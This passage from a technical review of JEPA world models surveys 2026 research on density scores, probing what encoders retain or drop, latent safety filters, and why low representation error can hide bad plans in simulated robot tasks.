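In *LeCellModel*, the most careful practical test, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) trained a small JEPA on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, using the same Gaussian penalty as LeWorldModel. Their data depart from the theorem's assumptions, so they treat the score as relative and compare cells only with others of the same type. Across types, the score mostly tracked abundance, with a rank correlation of 0.86 in heart tissue.

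To check whether low scores pick out rare states, they mixed resting immune cells with a minority (1% to 10%) exposed to a signalling protein and hid the labels from the model. In the three combinations of protein and cell type with an established response, the score separated exposed from resting cells with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.91. With 10% exposed cells, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than that of the best of seven other methods, but at 1% a simpler method did slightly better in two of the three combinations. In a fourth combination, where the response was weak, the score's AUROC was 0.67 to 0.71.

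An alarm with these results would still raise many false alarms. When 1% of the cells were exposed, the share of flagged cells that were truly exposed, averaged over alarm thresholds, was between 2% and 16%.

The same experiment showed a problem with a more obvious way to detect unusual inputs, which is to flag those whose representations lie far from the others. In the three combinations with an established response, two such distance measures had AUROCs of 0.14 to 0.31, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The encoder had packed the rare cells into a small region, so by distance they looked more typical than the resting cells.

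Karin and colleagues explain both results by how training treats small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the cells has 1% of the weight in the Gaussian penalty. If a few genes can predict the group's representation, the encoder needs to respond strongly to only a few directions of change. The encoder's other stretch factors are then small, which lowers the score. A low score therefore indicates a state that is both rare and easy to predict.

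The score also depends on how the encoder was trained. With a weaker penalty that controls only variances and correlations, the lowest-scoring 1% of cells contained 37% of one rare group of immune cells, down from 69%. The same formula did little better than chance when applied to the encoder of scVI, a generative model of cells. Karin and colleagues say they can't yet separate the model's uncertainty from rarity. The rare cells in the controlled test were in the training data, so the test doesn't cover a case like the glass ball. Karin and colleagues leave open how to interpret the score for cells outside the training data.

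Computing the score takes a lot of computation because it requires the whole Jacobian for every input. Karin and colleagues estimate that a network with over 100 million parameters would need about 2,000 times as much computation per cell as their small one. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, needed the score repeatedly while generating a single image and found exact computation impractical, so they estimated only the three to nine largest singular values in their main experiments. On 1,000 photographs of faces, the first nine accounted for 78.7% of the variance in singular values between images, and the rest added a nearly constant amount, which doesn't affect a ranking. The rest might not be nearly constant for inputs unlike the faces, where an alarm matters most. Even with the shortcut, generating an image took 10.4 seconds instead of 1.45.

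Park and Um steered a diffusion model towards low JEPA-SCORE values to make it produce rare images. Among the 25 lowest-scoring pictures in a standard test set, 60% were birds and 24% were planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. In a separate study, 31 participants judged the steered images more atypical than images from other methods in 77% to 81% of comparisons. This result is useful because it comes from human judgement, whereas most of Park and Um's other measurements of rarity rely on JEPA-SCORE itself.

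### Frames that share a representation

An encoder that turns 150,528 numbers into 192 can give many frames the same representation. Balestriero and colleagues prove that the Gaussian requirement then determines the density only up to a reshuffling among those frames. Suppose the encoder gives cracked and intact balls the same representation, and 1% of the balls are cracked. If s₁ and s₂ are the changes in volume at the intact and the cracked frame, the requirement fixes only a sum, which in suitable units is

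0.99/s₁ + 0.01/s₂ = 1

The values s₁ = 1.98 and s₂ = 0.02 satisfy this equation and correctly make intact balls 99 times as common as cracked ones. But s₁ = s₂ = 1 also satisfies it and makes both equally common. So does s₁ = 0.995 with s₂ = 1.99, which makes cracked balls twice as common. Training towards a Gaussian doesn't favour the correct pair over the other two.

The score is calculated from the frame as well as the encoder, so the rule that no calculation on a representation can recover what the encoder dropped does not apply. A cracked ball could receive a different score from an intact one even if the encoder dropped the crack, but the theory gives no reason to trust that difference.

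Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, are more optimistic about how much encoders keep. They show that if every input in the data has its own representation, matching the representations to a model distribution is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the data. For encoders that merge some inputs, they use the equation

entropy of representations = entropy of data + average score − folding entropy

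Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and folding entropy is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the representation is known. One argument is that training discourages folding, because giving different inputs the same representation makes the representations less spread out. Another is that an encoder has room to keep almost everything about the input, since representations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while the intrinsic dimension of image data is typically estimated at a few tens.

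An encoder can still omit small amounts of information despite this pressure. If it ignores only the warning lamp that lights in 1% of frames, the folding entropy is 0.08 bits. The Gaussian penalty fixes the left side of the equation and the data fix the first term on the right, so an average score 0.08 bits higher exactly offsets the omission. Mikulasch and Zenke acknowledge that folding can survive if the model allows extreme stretching, but ignoring the lamp requires very little stretching. Spare dimensions don't guarantee that the encoder represents the lamp either, because distorted copies of slow variables can fill them.

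### From frames to forecasts

JEPA-SCORE rates a frame, but the user of a world model needs to assess a forecast. If the model predicts that a ball will pass left of the post and the ball passes right, the resulting frame may still be ordinary and score high. A planner can't apply the score to a predicted representation, because there is no frame at which to calculate the Jacobian. In DINO-WM, the score would also reflect how common a frame is among the images used to pretrain the DINOv2 encoder. A frame could be common among those images but unlike the robot recordings used to train the predictor.

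The theorem for complete JEPAs also assumes that training has reached its optimum, and its proof assumes that the prediction error there is zero. The error can be zero when the task is to match two altered copies of one photograph, but for the ball at the post it can be zero only if the encoder discards which side the ball passed on.

In principle, though, the score can turn a representation error into a likelihood. If squared error stands for a Gaussian of fixed width w, and every frame has its own representation, the change-of-variables formula that Mikulasch and Zenke use gives

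log q(x′ | x, a) = −‖p(f(x), a) − f(x′)‖² / 2w² + score(x′) + constant

where the constant depends on w. This would solve the problem of arbitrary units. Shrinking every representation and w tenfold lowers the score by exactly as much as it raises the constant, so the total stays the same. An auditor could then compare a JEPA with a generative model on the same footage, although only after the real frame had arrived.

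The result is a valid probability only if the encoder gives every frame a different representation. Suppose the JEPA predicts everything except the lamp perfectly, and its encoder ignores the lamp without changing any other slope. The formula then assigns 100% probability to both the lit frame and the dark frame, for a total of 200%. A correct generative model has to divide 100% between them, so the JEPA would get the better likelihood because it ignores the lamp. An auditor would have to find out which frames share a representation before using the formula.

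## Experiments on what the encoder keeps and what it drops

To find out which differences between frames an encoder drops, researchers train other networks to recover information from its representations. If the case for JEPAs is right, the missing information should be both unpredictable and irrelevant. Trained encoders do drop random noise, but in some experiments they have also dropped a dot that the agent was steering and an obstacle in its way.

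### Probes and decoders

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to estimate one quantity, such as the ball's position, from a frozen encoder's representation. The researcher encodes frames in which the position is known, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the representation's numbers. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can also find information that a weighted sum misses.

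If a probe succeeds on new frames, the representation contains information about the quantity. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, use a standard inequality to measure how much:

information ≥ uncertainty without the probe − average loss of the probe

Suppose half the balls are cracked, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.15 bits, so the representation contains at least 0.85 bits about the crack. If the probe always answers 50%, its loss is 1 bit, and the inequality guarantees only that the representation contains at least 0 bits, which is true of every representation, including one that records the crack perfectly. A failed probe therefore proves only that this probe, trained on these examples, did not find the quantity.

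Maes and colleagues report a case where a linear probe missed information that the encoder had kept. In a simple navigation task, the linear probe located the agent from DINO-WM's features with a squared error of 0.488, on a scale where always guessing the average gives about 1. A small neural network given the same features had an error of 0.000.

A decoder renders the representation as an image, so a person may notice missing information that nobody had thought to test for. But the decoder can also fill in what the representation lacks. If a post stood in the same place in every training frame, the decoder can draw it there even when the representation doesn't encode it. When Maes and colleagues decoded LeWorldModel's rollouts, the images showed the layout of the scene and the movement of a cube but did not preserve the angle of the robot's gripper.

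### A dot on a noisy background

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) describes an early test on 17-frame videos of a single dot moving in a square of 28 by 28 pixels. The models received the dot's exact displacement as the action, so its movement was fully predictable. Sobal and colleagues trained two JEPAs on a million videos, one with VICReg, a penalty that controls only variances and correlations, and one with SimCLR, which pushes the representations of different videos apart. For comparison, they trained a model with the same encoder and predictor to reconstruct the frames. They then used a linear probe to read the dot's position from rollouts that started at the first frame.

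The researchers added distracting backgrounds made of random pixels or photographs. When the background changed in every frame, all the methods worked, though reconstruction had to be retuned for stronger noise and the JEPAs did not. When the background stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos, the JEPAs failed, while reconstruction still worked well with backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

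Sobal and colleagues show that a JEPA can reach zero loss in the fixed case without recording the dot. The encoder copies the background and the predictor repeats it. The copied values differ between videos and are uncorrelated, which satisfies the penalty. The random background has 784 independent pixels, more than enough to fill a representation of 512 numbers.

In a second experiment, each video contained three dots. The model's actions controlled one, another moved at random, and the third stayed still. The table gives the probe's error as a fraction of the square's side.

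| Training method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Recovering the action | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| No training | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The probe located the controlled dot less accurately with the VICReg model than with an untrained network. Reconstruction preserved both dots whose positions could be predicted. Because the probe took rollouts as input, some of the JEPAs' error may come from the predictor rather than the encoder. The videos are also far simpler than real footage. Sobal and colleagues hypothesize that a JEPA trained on dashcam video might follow the clouds instead of the traffic.

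### Why training favours steady features

*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a network of L linear layers, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Each input feature has a regression coefficient ρ, its covariance with the prediction target divided by its variance. If the input and target are successive frames with the same statistics, ρ is the correlation between one frame and the next. It is near 0 for a flickering pixel and 1 for a fixed background.

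*CaMBRAIN* (2026), a paper on brain recordings, restates their result as formulas for the weight that each feature ends up with:

JEPA: ρ^L  
reconstruction: ρ^(L/(L+1))

With five layers, a feature with ρ = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.59 in the JEPA and 0.92 under reconstruction. A noisier feature with ρ = 0.3 gets 0.002 and 0.37. The steadier feature's weight is therefore 243 times the noisier one's in the JEPA, but only 2.5 times under reconstruction. With one layer, the JEPA's ratio falls to 3. Littwin and colleagues likewise found that the bias toward steadier features largely disappears in shallow networks.

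These formulas help explain both of Sobal's results, since a preference for high ρ removes flicker and favours a fixed background. But they describe linear networks that receive no actions and take their targets from a copy of the encoder. LeWorldModel differs in all three respects.

Trained nonlinear networks show the same preference, and it can be useful. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stacked up to four JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, probes recovered the robot's location at every level, but its body pose became harder to recover at higher levels. The pose of the legs changes many times faster than the robot's location, so it is hard to predict far ahead. Planning with three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%.

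This is good evidence for LeCun's argument that dropping detail helps. However, the encoders selected features by how fast they changed, not by how important they were. A walking robot needs information about where its legs are, and this design works because the lowest level still records it. In the manipulation tasks, where the fastest and slowest parts of the scene changed at more similar speeds, the higher levels showed little selective loss.

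### What probes find in LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The table gives correlations between the true values and the predictions of nonlinear probes, with DINO-WM for comparison.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Gripper position | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gripper angle | 0.213 | 0.917 |
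| Joint velocity | 0.386 | 0.852 |
| Cube angle | 0.164 | 0.304 |

LeWorldModel records positions almost perfectly, but its probe for the gripper's angle accounts for less than 5% of the variation. DINO-WM's result shows that the angle is visible in the images. However, DINO-WM's pretrained encoder uses about 200 times as many vectors per frame, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of JEPA training. LeWorldModel can encode angles in other settings. On Push-T, where the task is to push a T-shaped block to a target position, the correlation for the block's angle was 0.990.

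The low scores for the cube's angle are harder to interpret. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so the image may not determine the angle the probe has to predict. The probe on DINO-WM reached 0.852 for joint velocities, even though a single still frame doesn't show motion. It may have learned which speeds usually go with which poses, since a script moved the arm in the training data. If so, it could fail when the arm moves differently.

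A good probe result also doesn't guarantee good planning. In the navigation task, probes located the agent as accurately from LeWorldModel's representations as from those of PLDM, an earlier JEPA, but LeWorldModel planned less well. Maes and colleagues conclude that the cause lies elsewhere, such as in the predictor or the planning procedure.

Keeping more detail can reduce performance. When researchers added a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel's training, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that the extra loss made the encoder record visual detail that didn't matter for the task. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) supports this view by citing earlier theory by Balestriero and LeCun, which holds that learning by reconstruction can produce features uninformative for perception.

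Probes of the V-JEPA family, Meta's large video models, test for much broader kinds of information. *UniJEPA* (2026) lists V-JEPA 2's accuracy as 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a set of short clips labeled by action, such as pushing an object from left to right. The original V-JEPA scored 67.4%. On kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, the score for including the next action among five guesses rose from 31.8% to 39.7%. These scores show that the encoder retains much information about movement and objects. But a representation can distinguish pushing from lifting without recording whether the object is cracked, and an average over many action classes reveals little about any one detail.

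### Predictable and still missing

An encoder can also drop parts of the state that follow an exact rule. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies unstable systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart, in which small deviations grow unless a controller corrects them. It proves that for some linear systems an encoder can drop every unstable part of the state and still minimize a training loss that includes the Gaussian penalty LeWorldModel uses. The remaining parts vary enough to satisfy the penalty, and the predictor can forecast them without the unstable ones.

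In a simulation of the cart and pole, a controller that chose each action as a linear function of the representation succeeded in none of ten trials after standard JEPA training. But a planner that searched through many action sequences succeeded in all ten with the same models, so the representation still contained usable information about the pole that the linear controller failed to use. A linear probe can miss information in the same way.

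Their remedy is to train another network to recover the actions from the first and last representations of a sequence. If two action sequences led to different states with the same representation, that network couldn't recover which sequence had occurred. In the linear case, perfect recovery therefore means that the encoder has kept everything the actions can change within the sequence. With this training, the linear controller succeeded in all ten trials. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) also finds that forward prediction is insufficient, but objects that perfect recovery only shows that a stabilizing controller exists, which an engineer may still be unable to derive from the learned model.

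Training an encoder to recover actions does little to make it record things that the actions don't affect. In the three-dot experiment, the model trained this way located the controlled dot but not the stationary one. The same failure could matter on a robot, because a stationary object can be a hazard.

### Dangers the camera can't see and dangers the encoder drops

A safety filter checks each action that a planner proposes and replaces any that it predicts will lead to an accident. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds such filters on the representations of world models, for failures visible to a camera, such as spilling the contents of a bag. If a representation lacks information about the hazard, the sensor may not have captured it or the encoder may have dropped it.

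Kim and colleagues studied the effect of the sensor with a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. An ordinary camera shows some melting but not the temperature. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with that camera alone, but lifted it every time when an infrared camera was added. The world model was a version of Dreamer, which learns by reconstruction, so generative models have this problem too.

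By the measure described above, the ordinary camera's representation provided at least 22% of the information needed to tell whether the wax was overheating, compared with 80% for infrared. A probe on the ordinary camera's representation was still right 87% of the time, mostly because the wax was usually safe. When Kim and colleagues weighted safe and unsafe frames equally, the probe's accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

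They then trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often too early. The information measure did not improve. The model appears to have learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't infer the wax's temperature.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera showed spilled rice clearly, and a probe detected spills with 99% accuracy. But a model without touch sensing couldn't tell in advance whether the bottle was full. It gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. A probe's success on the current frame may therefore be weak evidence of whether the model can forecast the same event.

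*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) isolated the encoder's contribution. In the simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block that is visible in the camera images. The world model is a JEPA trained with the action-recovery method of Toso and colleagues. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action caused a collision in one scene and was safe in the other.

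The encoder gave the two scenes in a pair almost the same representation. The median distance between their representations was about a hundred-thousandth of that between unrelated scenes, and the filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs. A filter using a separate encoder, trained on the same kind of images to predict collisions, decided correctly for both scenes in 86% of pairs. The images therefore showed the block, but the JEPA encoder had dropped it. Adding the collision labels to the JEPA's training raised its share of correctly decided pairs only from 0% to 10%.

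Comparing two encoders on the same camera images is a practical way to find where information was lost. If two scenes produce identical images, no encoder can tell them apart. If a second encoder can find a hazard that is missing from the first one's output, the first encoder dropped it. If both fail, the cause remains uncertain, because the second encoder may have had too little training data.

The block's absence from the JEPA's representation made the filter worse in ways that an overall error rate did not show. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter on the JEPA's representation met this target, mainly by catching collisions with the walls, but it accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block. It also refused 30% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the filter with its own encoder. The planner reached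 39% of the reachable goals with the JEPA-based filter and 72% with the filter that had its own encoder, although the latter allowed more wall contacts.

These results show that a JEPA can plan even when its representation leaves out a visible obstacle. They come from one maze and a single training run of the JEPA. It was trained with action recovery instead of LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty, so the results don't show that LeWorldModel would drop the block.

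### Only quantities with names

Mootz and colleagues could test for the block because they had put it there and the simulator recorded its position. Maes and colleagues probed eight quantities in the cube task, all of them positions, angles, velocities or the state of the gripper, so we can't tell from their results whether the representation records the cube's colour or a scratch on its surface. To probe for cracks in real balls, someone first has to think of cracks and then label enough cracked and intact balls.

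## Simulator experiments where a small representation error hides a bad prediction

After a simulated robot pushes a ball, researchers can restore the exact state before the push, including the speed of every joint, and try a different push. They can't do this with a real robot. The simulator also records the true position of every object, so researchers can compare a model's error in representation space with its physical error. In these comparisons, they have found bad forecasts with low representation errors, even when the encoder had kept the information that the forecast needed.

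### The lowest error came from a collapsed encoder

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme case. It compares normal LeWorldModels with versions trained without the Gaussian penalty, whose encoders collapsed. The collapsed models' forecasts five steps ahead had a squared error of about two millionths, more than 10,000 times smaller than normal, but the planner reached a smaller share of its goals on every task.

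| Task | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block to a target) | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom (move between two rooms) | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher (bring a two-joint arm to a target pose) | 56% | 18% |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 74% | 48% |

Most of these rates come from a single set of 50 attempts, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but chance can't explain a fall from 92% to 2%. The collapsed model has the smaller representation error, so anyone choosing between the two models by that error would pick it.

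Developers can easily catch collapse, though, by measuring how much the representations vary from frame to frame. The rest of Min and colleagues' study concerns healthy models, which pass this check.

### One start, 300 plans

A planner has to choose the best of several actions, and a model's average error doesn't measure whether it ranks those actions correctly. Suppose three different nudges would move the ball to 1, 2 and 3 centimetres along the table, and the goal is at 10. One model predicts 6, 7 and 8, which gives a mean squared error of 25, but it correctly ranks the third nudge as the best. Another model predicts 3, 2 and 1. Its mean squared error is only 2.7, but a planner using it would choose the first nudge, which is the worst.

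Min and colleagues separate these two kinds of error with an exact formula. Let pⱼ be the predicted representation for plan j and zⱼ the encoder's representation of what really followed, and let p̄ and z̄ be their averages over all plans from the same start. Then

average of ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The term ‖p̄ − z̄‖² is the error shared by all plans, and the remaining term is the error in the differences between plans. The model that predicted 6, 7 and 8 has only shared error, and the model that predicted 3, 2 and 1 has only error in the differences.

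Shared error can still lead to a bad choice. If the goal were at 5 centimetres instead of 10, the model that predicted 6, 7 and 8 would also choose the first nudge, because 6 is closest to 5. But a shared error in only the brightness of the room wouldn't change the order of the nudges. The effect of shared error on a choice depends on its direction in representation space as well as its size.

For the main test, Min and colleagues took 256 new starting states in each of the four tasks and ran 300 action sequences from each. They tested four models on the same sequences: PLDM, DINO-WM, PreJEPA (which, like DINO-WM, trains a predictor on frozen DINOv2 features) and DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer. The shared error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

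They then used the true outcomes to correct either the shared error or the differences in each forecast, leaving the other as it was. They measured how well the model's ranking of the 300 plans matched the plans' physical distances from the goal, and how close the 30 top-ranked plans actually came to it. In six of the 14 combinations, correcting the differences gave better results on both measures than correcting the shared error, even though it left more error behind. Correcting the shared error was not clearly better on either measure in any of the 16 combinations.

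The most striking result came from an earlier run of DINO-WM on Reacher with 64 starts. Correcting the shared part removed 92% of the squared error, but the rank correlation between the model's ranking and the true one rose only from 0.633 to 0.635. Correcting the differences removed only 8% of the error but raised the correlation to 0.836.

The result doesn't hold for every model. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues averaged the actions of the 30 top-ranked plans and executed the average in the simulator. Correcting the shared error then worked better on Push-T and Reacher. The main test also used plans from LeWorldModel's planner, and the other models' planners might have proposed different ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that only one part of the error matters.

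### How training lowers the error without improving the choice

Squared error can reward a model for predicting that actions make little difference. Min and colleagues describe the predicted differences between plans with two numbers. The gain, g, is their size relative to the true differences. The cosine, c, measures whether they point in the right direction, from 1 for perfect agreement to 0 for none. The error in the differences, relative to the size of the true differences, is then

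1 + g² − 2gc

A model that predicts the same outcome for every action has a gain of 0 and an error of 1. A model with a larger gain can have a higher error if its direction is poor. On Push-T, 20 steps ahead, LeWorldModel had a gain of 0.71 and a cosine of about 0.18, which gives an error of 1.25. After 500 more training updates with squared error, the gain was 0.25 and the error about 0.98. The direction had not measurably improved, and the error fell because the model predicted smaller effects for every action. After the same updates, the planner's success rate on Push-T fell from 89% to 82%.

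Ordinary training shows a similar pattern. Over ten passes through the Push-T data, LeWorldModel's error on the test plans fell by 82%. The shared part of the error fell by 88%, but the error in the differences fell by only 22%. The rank correlation between the model's ranking and the true one rose from 0.06 to 0.19, so the model still ranked the plans poorly. These results come from one training run per task, and the correlation fluctuated between passes.

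Min and colleagues tried several training objectives that directly target the differences, but none produced a confirmed gain in success over the same amount of ordinary training. On Reacher, one objective reduced the error in the differences by 8%, but the success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, a change well within the range of chance.

### Replacing the forecast with the real outcome

A bad ranking can come from the predictor, the encoder or the way the planner measures distance to the goal. To find out which, Min and colleagues ranked each set of 300 plans twice. One ranking used the predicted representations, as a planner would. For the other, they ran each plan in the simulator, encoded the outcome and measured the distance from that representation to the goal. The table gives the rank correlation of each ranking with physical distance from the goal, averaged over 64 starts. A perfect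 ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.

| Model | Push-T | TwoRoom | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.193 → 0.631 | 0.060 → 0.300 | 0.464 → 0.975 | 0.020 → 0.033 |
| PLDM | 0.267 → 0.549 | 0.093 → 0.322 | 0.444 → 0.737 | 0.004 → −0.052 |
| PreJEPA | 0.097 → 0.516 | 0.080 → 0.642 | 0.518 → 0.793 | 0.035 → −0.001 |
| DINO-WM | 0.278 → 0.564 | 0.117 → 0.707 | 0.633 → 0.700 | 0.033 → −0.004 |
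| DreamerV3 | 0.017 → 0.293 | 0.137 → 0.700 | 0.270 → 0.740 | 0.013 → −0.042 |

On Reacher, LeWorldModel's encoder ranks real outcomes almost perfectly, so it has kept the information the task needs, and the distance to the goal is meaningful. The ranking gets much worse when the predictor supplies the outcomes, so the prediction is clearly wrong. Outside Cube, using real outcomes instead of predicted ones gave a statistically clear improvement in 13 of 15 combinations. For LeWorldModel, the 30 plans that looked best from the predicted outcomes and the 30 that looked best from the real ones had between 2.6 and 4.1 plans in common, depending on the task, compared with 3 expected by chance.

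Part of the gap may come from information the predictor never received, such as how fast the arm was moving. When Min and colleagues gave PLDM as many real past frames as it could use, its correlation on Reacher rose from 0.444 to 0.718, close to the 0.737 it reached with real outcomes.

On Cube, the ranking is useless even with real outcomes, so better forecasts wouldn't help. Either the encoder dropped the cube's position or the distance to the goal fails to reflect it, and the test could fail for either reason. For LeWorldModel, the probes of Maes and colleagues suggest that the distance is at fault, since they recovered the cube's position with a correlation of 0.999. The planner sums the squared differences in all 192 numbers, and the cube may account for little of the total.

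In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) demonstrate this problem with a ball that has to go through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. They placed the ball at every legal position, encoded each image with I-JEPA, and measured how far each encoding was from the goal image's. Even without any forecasting, positions just across the wall from the goal could have encodings close to the goal's, although the ball would have to travel a long way round to reach it.

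They left the encoder and predictor unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the distance. The network learned mainly from the rule that later frames of a successful run should usually be closer to the goal than earlier ones. Success rose from 54% to 98% in this task and from 82% to 96% in a maze. In the 23 cases where the wall blocked the straight path to the goal, the adjusted distance raised the number of successes from 4 to 22. A misleading distance can therefore cause bad plans even when the forecasts are accurate, so representation error can't reveal the problem.

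DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing images, but it shows the same mismatch as the JEPAs. It accounts for two of the six combinations in which correcting the smaller part of the error gave better choices, and its rankings improved on the same three tasks when real outcomes replaced forecasts. Learning to reconstruct images therefore doesn't make a model's latent forecasts reliable for choosing between actions. However, Min and colleagues scored plans by distance in DreamerV3's latent state, whereas Dreamer normally learns a policy from predicted rewards. They also compared latent states rather than decoded frames, so a person looking at the frames might still have noticed the mistakes.

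### Plausible states that never occur

All these tests need the true outcomes of plans, which a robot doesn't have when it chooses an action. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning sign in the forecast itself. They studied DINO-WM on two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. In one PointMaze rollout, the model's forecasts matched reality at first. By step 17, the representation still looked ordinary, but the decoded image showed the agent in a part of the maze it never visited.

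Alrasheed and colleagues call such an error a latent hallucination and distinguish two types. An *unreachable state* is one that no action could produce from the current state, such as one where the agent has passed through a wall. An *incorrect action outcome* is a state that some other action could produce, but not the action the agent took. For example, the robot nudges the ball left and the model predicts that it rolls right.

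Their detector, MEND, is a network trained only on real transitions. During training, it receives the current representation and a noisy copy of the next one, and learns to remove the noise. In use, it receives the world model's forecast instead of the noisy copy. If the forecast needs a large correction to become a plausible next state, MEND flags it. The method needs no labelled failures, and it works before the next frame arrives, so it can check every step of a rollout.

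To test MEND, Alrasheed and colleagues counted the half of the forecasts with the larger representation errors as wrong and the other half as right. MEND separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze. A simpler detector, which fitted a single Gaussian to valid states, reached 0.65 on Wall and 0.63 on PointMaze.

MEND can also locate the part of the image where the forecast is wrong. DINO-WM represents each frame as 196 patches. In one-step forecasts, the fifth of the patches that MEND rated most suspicious contained about a third of the total error. Late in a rollout, that fifth contained more than 80%. The average error in those patches was then at least 16 times the average elsewhere, so averaging over the whole frame can make a severe local error look mild. The ball on the table occupies only a few patches, so the model could put it in the wrong place while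 predicting the rest of the frame almost perfectly.

MEND checks whether any action could lead to the predicted state, so it does not flag a state that another action could produce but the chosen action would not. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to detect these errors with another network, which inferred the action from the current representation and the prediction. A mismatch between the inferred and real actions was supposed to indicate an error, but the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. The world model receives the action as an input, and even its wrong predictions are usually consistent with that action.

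More generally, MEND can't detect a wrong forecast that is still a valid state. Generative models have the same weakness, because a predicted frame with the ball in the wrong place can look normal. The test also measured errors in representation space, so it didn't count mistakes about details that DINOv2 had dropped.

MEND's corrections reduced one-step forecast error by only 6% on Wall and 3% on PointMaze, and nobody has yet tested whether this helps a planner.

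### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

Even an unbiased model can mislead a planner that searches through many plans. Suppose 300 plans would all leave the ball 10 centimetres from the goal, and the model's estimates of that distance are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest estimate will typically be about 4 centimetres. The planner picks that plan because the model underestimates its distance the most. A longer search finds larger underestimates.

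*CriticJEPA* measures the effect on H-JEPA's planner in the maze with the four-legged robot. The planner improves its plans in steps, following the gradient of the predicted distance to the goal. From 720 saved states, the researchers ran the plans in the simulator after different numbers of steps. The true distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then stopped falling and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and after 90 steps it was 16.7 lower than the true distance.

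The same predictor was better at judging plans that the search had not optimized. Given eight action sequences from the training recordings, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Given eight plans produced by the gradient search, it picked the best one 12% of the time, and its ranking had almost no correlation with the true one (rank correlation −0.03). The same effect may partly explain LeWorldModel's poor rankings in Min and colleagues' test, since their 300 plans came from the last round of a search with that model.

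*CriticJEPA* addresses the problem by searching less. A separate network, trained on the recordings, proposes plans that suit the goal. The planner improves them for only five steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposals, and the world model then chooses among them. With the same world model as before, success in the maze rose from 68% to 89% with about a twenty-sixth of the computation, and success on Push-T rose from 43% to 57%.

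#### Actions unlike the training data

A search can also go wrong from its first step. The usual planner draws its first candidates from a Gaussian. For a four-legged robot, these are unrelated random commands to eight joints, while the training recordings contain coordinated walking. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this mismatch as the most likely cause of failures on distant goals.

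Their method learns a code for each short action sequence and trains the codes to follow the same Gaussian from which the planner draws. A decoder then turns any code that the planner draws into actions that resemble the recordings for the robot's current state. The paper proves a limit on the error of a one-step forecast for the planner's first candidates:

error on candidates ≤ error on training actions + B · √(mismatch / 2)

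Here B is the largest possible error, and the mismatch is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A mismatch of 0.02 adds at most a tenth of B, but a mismatch of 2 can add as much as B, so the limit then guarantees nothing.

Couso Coddou and colleagues tried this with three JEPAs, including LeWorldModel and PLDM. Averaged over four tasks, success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. When the robot had to cross two cells of a maze, success rose from 0.4% to 38%. Codes trained without the term that matches them to the Gaussian did not produce this gain, which supports the paper's explanation.

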